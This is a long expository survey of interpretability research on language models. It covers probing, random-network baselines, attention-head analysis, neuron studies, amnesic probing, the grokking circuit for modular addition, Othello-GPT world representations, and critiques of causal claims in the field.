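A probe that needs only a few examples can encode most of the labels in few bits. In a control task, it has to learn each word's label separately, so the labels keep taking many bits to encode until it has seen many more examples.

The variational code instead counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. Weights that need less precision take fewer bits, and training removes neurons that take more bits to describe than they save on the labels. For a probe on ELMo's first layer, this left 55 and 35 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers when the labels were real parts of speech, but 272 and 260 when they were random.

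The clearest test used ELMo's layer 0, which holds the word vectors before any context is added. Probes were more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The variational code correctly separated the two, giving a description length of 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs at that layer, accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly eight times, while description length ranked them correctly every time.

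Description length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the weights above them with random ones. For labelling phrases, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 77.6%, while the online code nearly doubled in length, from 570 to 1,081 kilobits. But for coreference at the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), although the online code was shorter for the trained one.

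The method is still in use: *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The scanner had measured many small regions, and the analysis had not corrected for some of them matching the pictures by chance.

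Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They use "dead salmon" to mean an explanation that a method produces for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. They list cases for probes, saliency maps and newer methods. Sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and searches for circuits (connected components that together produce a behaviour) can return plausible explanations of random networks.

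In a simple demonstration, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights. They averaged the activations at each layer, extracted the main directions in which these varied, and checked whether any correlated with positive or negative reviews. Some correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance because the researchers deliberately did not correct for running many tests. A probe on the same network also did better than chance.

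A correction for multiple tests would remove the false correlations, but not the more difficult cases, where a random network really does preserve useful information from its input. For these, Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained model with many randomised copies of it. A researcher applies the same method to every copy and calculates:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (1 + number of random copies)

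With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A low value means the trained model's score would be unusual for a random network of the same design.

They tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each:

- **Sentiment in BERT:** Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. The later layers did show a rising advantage.
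- **Parts of speech in BERT:** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.
- **Locations in Pythia-160m, a small decoder-only model:** The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on it slightly, and by the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead of the random copies.

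The comparison with random layers estimates how much BERT's trained layers add. It doesn't show that most layers lack information about sentiment or parts of speech. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. Guessing is a poor baseline for measuring what the trained layers add, as Zhang and Bowman's results had already suggested in 2018. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge these earlier comparisons in probing, and their test turns the idea into a standard procedure that also applies to other methods.

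Even an explanation that passes the test may not be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a tiny network in which two components, A and B, each copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is "yes" if either component is "yes". A researcher who switches off B will find that the network still works, and may conclude that A is the whole mechanism. Switching off A instead could lead to the same conclusion about B. To find out that both matter, the researcher has to set each component in turn to "yes" while the input is "no". The output becomes "yes" each time, which an explanation containing only the other component would not predict.

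Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify what an explanation should predict, how they will measure its errors, and which kinds of explanation they will consider. They also want researchers to report the remaining error, the uncertainty, and, if several explanations fit equally well, all of those explanations. This lets readers see which test the researchers chose, although researchers can still choose one that favours their preferred explanation.

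Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements in interpretability so far, including limits on the size of probes, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. This is their reply to the possible objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. The basic comparison also takes little compute, since it requires no retraining of the model and 20 random copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

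## What did attention heads and single neurons reveal?

A probe can memorise its labels, which makes its accuracy hard to interpret. Attention weights and single neurons seemed to avoid this difficulty, because a researcher can read them from the network without training a probe. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers found attention heads that follow particular grammatical relations and neurons that track sentiment, number or tense. When some of them switched off these heads and neurons, the model did not always perform worse.

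### Heads that follow grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used each of the 144 attention heads in the smaller BERT as a classifier, without further training. For every word in a set of newspaper sentences, they took the other word with the most attention weight as the head's prediction and checked whether the two words had a given grammatical link. Many links can be guessed from position alone, so they compared each head with the best fixed rule, such as "choose the next word".

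| Grammatical link | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the keys") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object ("to the cabinet") | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun and a noun that modifies it | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb ("keys", "are") | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All links together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

No single head handled grammar as a whole, and the link between subject and verb, which matters most for "The keys to the cabinet are", was not among those that heads tracked best. Another head did fairly well at coreference, picking out a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention with the same main word worked 52% of the time, and a set of hand-written rules worked 69% of the time.

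To see how much grammar the heads contain between them, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights. It scores each candidate for the word that a given word depends on:

score = sum over all heads of (w × attention in one direction + u × attention in the other)

The probe learns one w and one u for each head. It found 61% of the correct links, and a second version, in which w and u could also vary with the two words involved, found 77%. The second version found only 30% when BERT's layers had random weights, so most of its success came from what BERT had learned.

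All of this evidence is correlational, since Clark and colleagues didn't change anything inside the model. They wanted to know what BERT had learned about language, and considered a head that follows a grammatical link an important finding even if BERT doesn't always use that head for a later task.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, did test whether BERT used such heads. They first sorted about 400 attention maps by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. Five patterns kept recurring:

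- attention to the special tokens that mark the start or end of a text
- attention to the previous or next token
- a mixture of these two
- attention within one sentence, when the input has two
- varied attention with no fixed structure

Kovaleva and colleagues thought only the last type was likely to reflect grammar or meaning. It made up 32% to 61% of the maps, depending on the task, and they treated these figures as upper limits.

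Two heads in BERT seemed to link words to the participants in a situation. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both gave a high weight to "he" when processing "agitated". Kovaleva and colleagues took versions of BERT fine-tuned on seven tasks and disabled heads by giving every token the same attention weight. Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any task. The attention pattern alone would have suggested that the heads mattered, but the tasks may not have required this information, or BERT may also have had it elsewhere.

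Disabling some other heads improved the results, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head and 3.2 for the whole first layer. Both of these gains came on the two smallest datasets, where a few examples can change the score noticeably.

### Pruning a translation model

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. Their encoder reads the English sentence and their decoder writes the translation. The encoder has 48 heads, but only a few had much influence on the output, according to a method that traces the output back through the network.

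The influential heads had three recognisable roles. Positional heads gave their highest weight to a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads followed a grammatical link at least 10% more accurately than a fixed rule. In each model, one head in the first layer pointed to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained at least one uncommon word.

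The remaining heads might still have done something useful that was harder to describe. To find out, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

quantity to minimise = translation error + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates, and a head with a closed gate has no effect. BLEU scores translation quality out of 100 by overlap with human translations. On a standard English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. The specialised heads were the last to be removed, and a model with 17 heads left still had heads in all the roles.

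Pruning is an intervention, but the encoder kept learning as its heads were removed, and some positional heads began to follow grammatical links as well. The result therefore shows how few heads the task needs after the model has adapted, not that the original model ignored the other 38. The extra heads seem to help during training. After pruning in both the encoder and the decoder, a model with 36 of its 144 heads scored 29.06 BLEU, compared with 28.56 for one that had the same 36 heads from the start.

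These results have lasted. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still cites Clark and colleagues on specialised heads and Voita and colleagues on safe pruning. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model, where pruning can leave about one head per feature the model has to detect. Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also cites both 2019 studies.

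### Does attention explain a prediction?

Many NLP papers had used attention to explain individual predictions by highlighting the words with the highest weights. The dispute over this practice mostly concerned models with an older design than BERT's. In these models, an LSTM reads the text in both directions, a single attention layer gives each word a weight, and a classifier receives the weighted average of the words' vectors.

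In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on tasks that included classifying film reviews, news and hospital records.

For the first test, they ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, the measure behind most saliency maps. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for posts about baseball or hockey. In a simpler model without the LSTM, it was about 0.65 for both.

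For the second, they shuffled the weights, or searched for weights as different as possible that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. One model gave a film review a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative, and put a high weight on "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the score at 0.01. Such alternative weights were often easy to find. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably determine the prediction and changing the weights did change it.

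In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar conclusion by setting attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest. In models that weight whole sentences, they first removed either the sentence with the highest weight or a random one. Removing the top sentence usually had the larger effect, but in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision. They then removed items in order of importance, ranked by attention or by gradient, until the decision changed. In every model with an LSTM-like or convolutional network before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did.

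Attention did much better in models where each word's vector contained no information from its neighbours. This suggests an explanation for both studies' results. After an LSTM has read the text, the vector at "waste" also carries information about other words, so a high weight there doesn't single out "waste" itself.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the finding about correlations but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A second set of weights also doesn't make the first meaningless, because a prediction can have more than one explanation.

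They proposed four tests. The first gave every word equal weight, which barely changed performance on the two news tasks. On one, F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. These tasks could not settle the question because they did not need attention. The second test retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. On some diabetes records, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's substitute weights looked less remarkable.

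For the third test, they trained a new model to produce similar predictions with different attention across the whole dataset:

quantity to minimise = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

On film reviews, one such model matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention weights. But for a given change in attention, predictions usually had to change more than Jain and Wallace's separate searches had implied.

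The fourth test fed fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too. It achieved these F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
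| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model with deliberately different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were much more useful than the substitutes. The original weights contained information about which words mattered, even though the LSTM could reach the same predictions without them.

### Faithful or plausible

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what the explanation is for. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. Substitute weights that produce the same prediction are a problem for anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation, but not for someone who only wants a plausible one.

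In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) used this dispute to argue that researchers must distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its prediction) from its plausibility (whether it convinces people). Both terms are older than the dispute. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with its supposed reasons. If those reasons are convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no reasons at all.

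They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps people. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with its decision. For the same reason, human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg didn't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and a critic can always find a case where it fails. They asked for a measure of how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or inputs. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended that researchers who want to know which words mattered use saliency methods, which exist for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the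 debate as unlikely to end soon.

Serrano and Smith cautioned that models with many heads, such as transformers, might behave differently, so the dispute doesn't refute what Clark and colleagues found in BERT. But it shows why a readable attention pattern is weak evidence about what caused a prediction.

### Neurons for sentiment, number and tense

Researchers who studied single neurons often both read their activations and intervened on them. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI trained a relative of the LSTM solely to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise positive and negative reviews from the model's 4,096 neurons, and found that it relied mostly on one of them. A threshold on that neuron alone classified 92.3% of film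 reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096.

That accuracy is only correlational evidence. Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron's value at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews, and the reviews became mostly positive or mostly negative, respectively. The negative reviews sometimes included positive sentences, and Radford and colleagues presented sample reviews rather than a measured success rate.

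Lakretz and colleagues went further towards explaining how a neuron works. Having found their two number units by switching off one unit at a time, they examined how each of the two stores the subject's number, using the LSTM's update rule:

new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate value

The network recomputes each gate's value, between 0 and 1, at every word. In a sentence like the cabinet example, the plural unit's input gate opens at "keys" and stores the number. At "cabinet", the input gate is almost closed, while the forget gate stays near 1 and preserves the stored value. Just before the verb, an output gate releases that value, and the unit's outgoing weights raise the scores of plural verbs relative to singular ones.

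The rest of the network follows the latest noun, and a linear probe on it could read the subject's number at first but gave the opposite answer by the second noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified another unit whose activity shows whether a phrase separates the subject from its verb. This unit connects strongly to the number units, which suggests that sentence structure helps control what those units store.

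In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues looked for important neurons without choosing a linguistic property in advance. They trained 18 LSTM models, most of them to translate English into one of five languages. They expected different models to learn similar important neurons, so one of their methods ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3.

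Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence, and others responded to brackets or verb tense. A tense neuron separated "recognizes" from "published" and detected the irregular past tense "held", but it also responded weakly to plural nouns such as "videos". Bau and colleagues changed the values of individual neurons to alter the tense, number and gender of translations, with varying success.

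They also ranked directions, each of which combines many neurons. Erasing five of the top directions lowered the BLEU score by about 15 points, nearly as much as erasing 50 neurons. Much of the information about which word the model was processing was spread over several neurons, so a search for single neurons would miss part of it.

### Neurons with several meanings

Single neurons can also respond to several unrelated things. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas looked for logical formulas to describe such neurons, with the form "A or B, but not C". One might respond to dog faces, cat bodies and car windows, for example. The method searches for the formula with the highest overlap:

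overlap = cases where the neuron is active and the formula is true / cases where at least one of these holds

Some image-recognition neurons combined related concepts in a meaningful way. In models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, some neurons reflected shortcuts, such as whether the sentences shared words, and these neurons were associated with lower accuracy. The formulas are correlational, but Mu and Andreas also intervened on the input. They used the formulas to choose words or image patches that would activate particular neurons, and inserting these changed the models' answers in predictable ways.

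A formula can still leave out much of what a neuron does. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) pointed out that the method considers only a neuron's highest activations. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) adds that the original search could miss a better formula. One explanation for the mixed meanings is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

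Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron can seem to have one clear meaning when it doesn't. They read the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT's final layer. Those from one dataset shared an obvious pattern, but those from another could suggest a different one. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

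Their evidence comes from reading activations, but the choice of sentences also affects the results of interventions. When Lakretz and colleagues switched off the singular unit, accuracy fell from 87% to 54% on constructed sentences with a plural noun between a singular subject and its verb, such as "The key to the cabinets". On a mixed set of sentences from real texts, it fell by less than 10%, so that test alone would have given little sign that the unit was special.

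## Does a model use everything that it encodes?

A task might not depend on information that a researcher can read from the model, as Kovaleva and colleagues found with two of BERT's attention heads. The same is true of information that a probe detects, so researchers can find out which properties are readable from a model's activations without finding out which algorithm produces its output.

David Marr's work on vision offers a way to state the difference. Marr proposed describing any system that processes information at three levels:

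- Computational: what the system computes, and why. For agreement, a language model has to choose the verb form that matches the subject.
- Algorithmic: how the system represents the information, and which steps it carries out. A model might store the subject's number until the verb arrives, or it might simply copy the number of the first noun.
- Implementational: which physical parts carry out those steps. In a network, these are the neurons, attention heads and weights.

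Agreement tests, with prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", measure success at the computational level. A probe gives evidence about part of the algorithmic level by finding a possible representation. It doesn't show whether any steps act on this representation, or what those steps are.

### Information that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task for which a property was useless and then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a standard dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same number of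 pairs with mixed tenses.

A probe then classified new sentences as past or present tense, where guessing would be right half the time. On one LSTM, its accuracy was 82.8% after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the mixed training. The results were similar for subject number and object number.

Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on a different task. When the LSTM started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63%. This was still above chance, and mixing tenses in the training sentences again made little difference.

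Ravichander and colleagues showed this more simply with an artificial task, in which an LSTM had to judge whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings, where it had no connection with the answer. A probe on the trained LSTM detected the "c" well above chance. Smaller LSTMs retained less information about it, which suggests that a network may keep information that the task doesn't require if it has spare capacity.

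Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers or conclude that probes are useless. Someone who wants to reuse a model's vectors for another task has good reason to ask what information the vectors contain, regardless of how it got there.

### Correcting an LSTM with its own probe

Two years earlier, Giulianelli and colleagues had used probes to test whether an LSTM uses the information they detect. They trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. Probes trained at positions between the subject and the verb worked well on one another's activations, but a probe trained at the subject did not work well at the later positions. The LSTM seemed to store the subject's number in one form at the subject and in another afterwards. In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

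They therefore intervened just after the subject. The probe predicted singular or plural, and they compared its prediction with the correct answer and adjusted the LSTM's activations to reduce the error:

new activations = old activations − 0.5 × gradient of the probe's error

The gradient measures how much the error would change if each activation changed slightly. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense sentences.

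There were only 41 natural sentences, so that gain amounts to three more correct answers. The gain of 18 correct answers on the 369 nonsense sentences is firmer evidence. It suggests that the probe had found something that affects the verb, not just a coincidental pattern in the activations. However, the method can't correct a model in ordinary use, because someone has to supply the right answer.

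### Making BERT forget

If a model uses a property, removing that property should make its predictions worse. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a way to remove one, mainly to stop classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender or race. A linear probe with two labels looks at a single direction, w, in the space of activations. If w has length one, this step removes that direction from an activation vector x:

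x′ = x − (w · x)w

The new vector has no component along w, since w · x′ = w · x − w · x = 0. The probe now gives every input the same score. For a property with more labels, the probe has several directions, and the step removes all of them. The step is a projection onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors for which its output is zero.

Another probe can often find the same property along a different direction. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a new probe on the projected vectors, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common label.

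They tried this on word vectors, using words that the vectors associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left it at 80.7%. But a small neural network could still separate the words with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds, so the method hides a property only from linear classifiers. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later found that a single well-chosen projection worked about as well and disturbed the other information less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) used nonlinear probes to choose what to remove.

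Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used repeated projection to remove a property from the final layer of the smaller BERT, then measured how well the model could still predict words. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions, because any large change might do damage. As another, they gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the last step. If accuracy then recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

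These are the results, in per cent, when BERT had to predict hidden words:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always choosing the most common label | BERT's word accuracy | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
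| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |
| Type of grammatical link (41 types) | 71.2 | 11.4 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The probes were about equally accurate for parts of speech and for the starts of phrases. Removing information about parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, while removing information about the starts of phrases lowered it by 0.8. The loss of part-of-speech information mainly affected grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions dropped from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

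For grammatical links, removing random directions lowered accuracy exactly as much as removing the chosen ones. The procedure had removed so many directions that little information of any kind remained, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 20.5%. Elazar and colleagues still conclude that BERT uses this information, but their evidence is weak. It comes from a version of the test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. In that version, removing the chosen directions lowered accuracy to 7.1%, while removing random ones lowered it to 12.3%.

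They also removed part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. When the words were hidden, this did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. When the words were visible, as in the pipeline study by Tenney and colleagues, it did the most damage at layer 11, whereas that study found parts of speech in the early layers. The two studies used different sizes of BERT, but the layers where a property was easy to read were clearly not always the ones where removing it mattered.

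A small effect at the final layer doesn't rule out that BERT used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. A large effect is also ambiguous, because the projection can remove other properties that correlate with the chosen one. The clear result for parts of speech still doesn't explain how BERT uses a part of speech to predict a particular word.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe an algorithm much more fully, but for a much simpler task. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums in training.

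From the network's weights and activations, they worked out the following steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. Combine the two numbers with standard identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The attention and feed-forward layers do this.
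3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, its maximum, when c is correct.
4. Add up the results for five frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

With only one frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost tying with the correct answer. A wrong answer that comes close at one frequency usually scores lower at the others, so the total across frequencies separates the correct answer more clearly.

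Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas. The formulas fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, and substituting them raised the network's loss (a measure of its error) by only 3% and did not change its accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the proposed algorithm worked better without the rest of the network's output.

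The account also explained a puzzling delay in training, called grokking. The network soon got every training sum right but failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it quickly learned to do those too. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm had been forming since about pass 1,400. The network later lost its memorised answers. It had therefore answered the training sums correctly in two different ways, first from memory and then by rotation, and nobody could have told from those answers alone which one it was using. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the study to show that mechanistic interpretability can help explain how a network learns, as well as how it works after training.

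Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks trained on modular addition learn different circuits when the training settings change, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that these circuits share. Researchers still use the task as a standard test case, as in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

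### The board inside Othello-GPT

Research on the board game Othello combined probes with interventions. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data did not include the board or the rules, but only 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves. When they trained it without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

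They then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% they had on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues followed Belinkov's advice on probing and intervened. They changed the activations until the probe detected a different disc on one square, using the probe's gradient much as Giulianelli and colleagues had, though without citing that study. They had to repeat the change at each later layer, because those layers also drew on information from before the change. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting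 both illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding in the same model. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. With these labels, a linear probe read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for colours. The model predicts moves for both players, and the current player's discs are black on one turn and white on the next. A weighted sum that detects black discs on Black's turns therefore detects white discs on White's turns, which is why the earlier linear probes, trained to identify colours,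 had failed.

This made the intervention simpler too. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty"

Here α sets the size of the change. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the earlier method's 0.12. The work appeared at BlackboxNLP.

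The encoded board still did not explain everything Othello-GPT does. If the model always computed the board and then the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of a game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and more often towards the end. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that the model also uses shortcuts, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game. Changing the encoded board in late positions still changed the moves as expected, so the model does use the board, but probably not as part of a single algorithm.

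*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the probing to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The probes recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, and the models had learned similar features of it. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one network, though it is stronger evidence of what the models encode than of how they choose a move.

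### Properties or algorithms?

The main practical argument for studying properties is that the method scales. Anyone with labelled examples and access to the activations can run the same probe on a large model, on every layer, or in many languages. Properties also matter to linguists for their own sake. If a network that has only seen text distinguishes subjects from objects, this is evidence about what a learner can pick up without built-in grammar. This argument holds even if the network doesn't use the distinction in a particular task, but it needs comparisons with random networks and control tasks to show that the distinction came from training and not from the probe.

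Knowing the algorithm lets a researcher predict more. Researchers used the account of modular addition to predict the effect of removing each frequency, and to detect progress that was not visible in the network's answers. Predicting how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions requires this kind of explanation. But researchers have recovered such algorithms mostly for small networks and narrow tasks with exactly known answers, unlike predicting English text, where no formula determines every next word.

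The Othello studies suggest that researchers do not always have to choose between probing a model and tracing its mechanisms. A probe found a representation of the board, and interventions confirmed that the model used it. Without the probe, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg would not have known what to trace. They used the linear code for the board to trace how the first layer's attention heads record which squares are no longer empty.

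### Does the wording match the evidence?

Two position papers from 2026 examine whether researchers claim more about causes than their methods can support. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: a researcher can predict refusals from the activations.
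- Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses.
- Counterfactual: for one particular request that the model answered, a different activation would have made it refuse.

One study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording could suggest a stronger kind of causal claim than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper used activation patching, which is an intervention, and then described its result as "the circuit", as though there could be no other.

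This figure depends heavily on how Joshi and colleagues classified the words. They counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the property. Treating some conventional phrases as harmless lowers the figure to 47.0%. Language models did most of the labelling, and seven of them agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

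In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) look for identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal conclusion. For example, if patching a component changes the output, a researcher may conclude that the component normally produces the behaviour. That conclusion assumes that the patch did not activate another pathway that is usually idle.

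Lin and Liu deliberately chose ten well-known papers and found that none had a section listing such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report the same for a larger set of 30 papers, but the people who coded that set read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which aren't enough to tell what sections a paper contains. Depending on the coding rule, between 19 and 26 of the 30 offered a performance measure, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, in place of the assumptions. Under the stricter rule, this applied to all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute the difference partly to published work on how patching can mislead.

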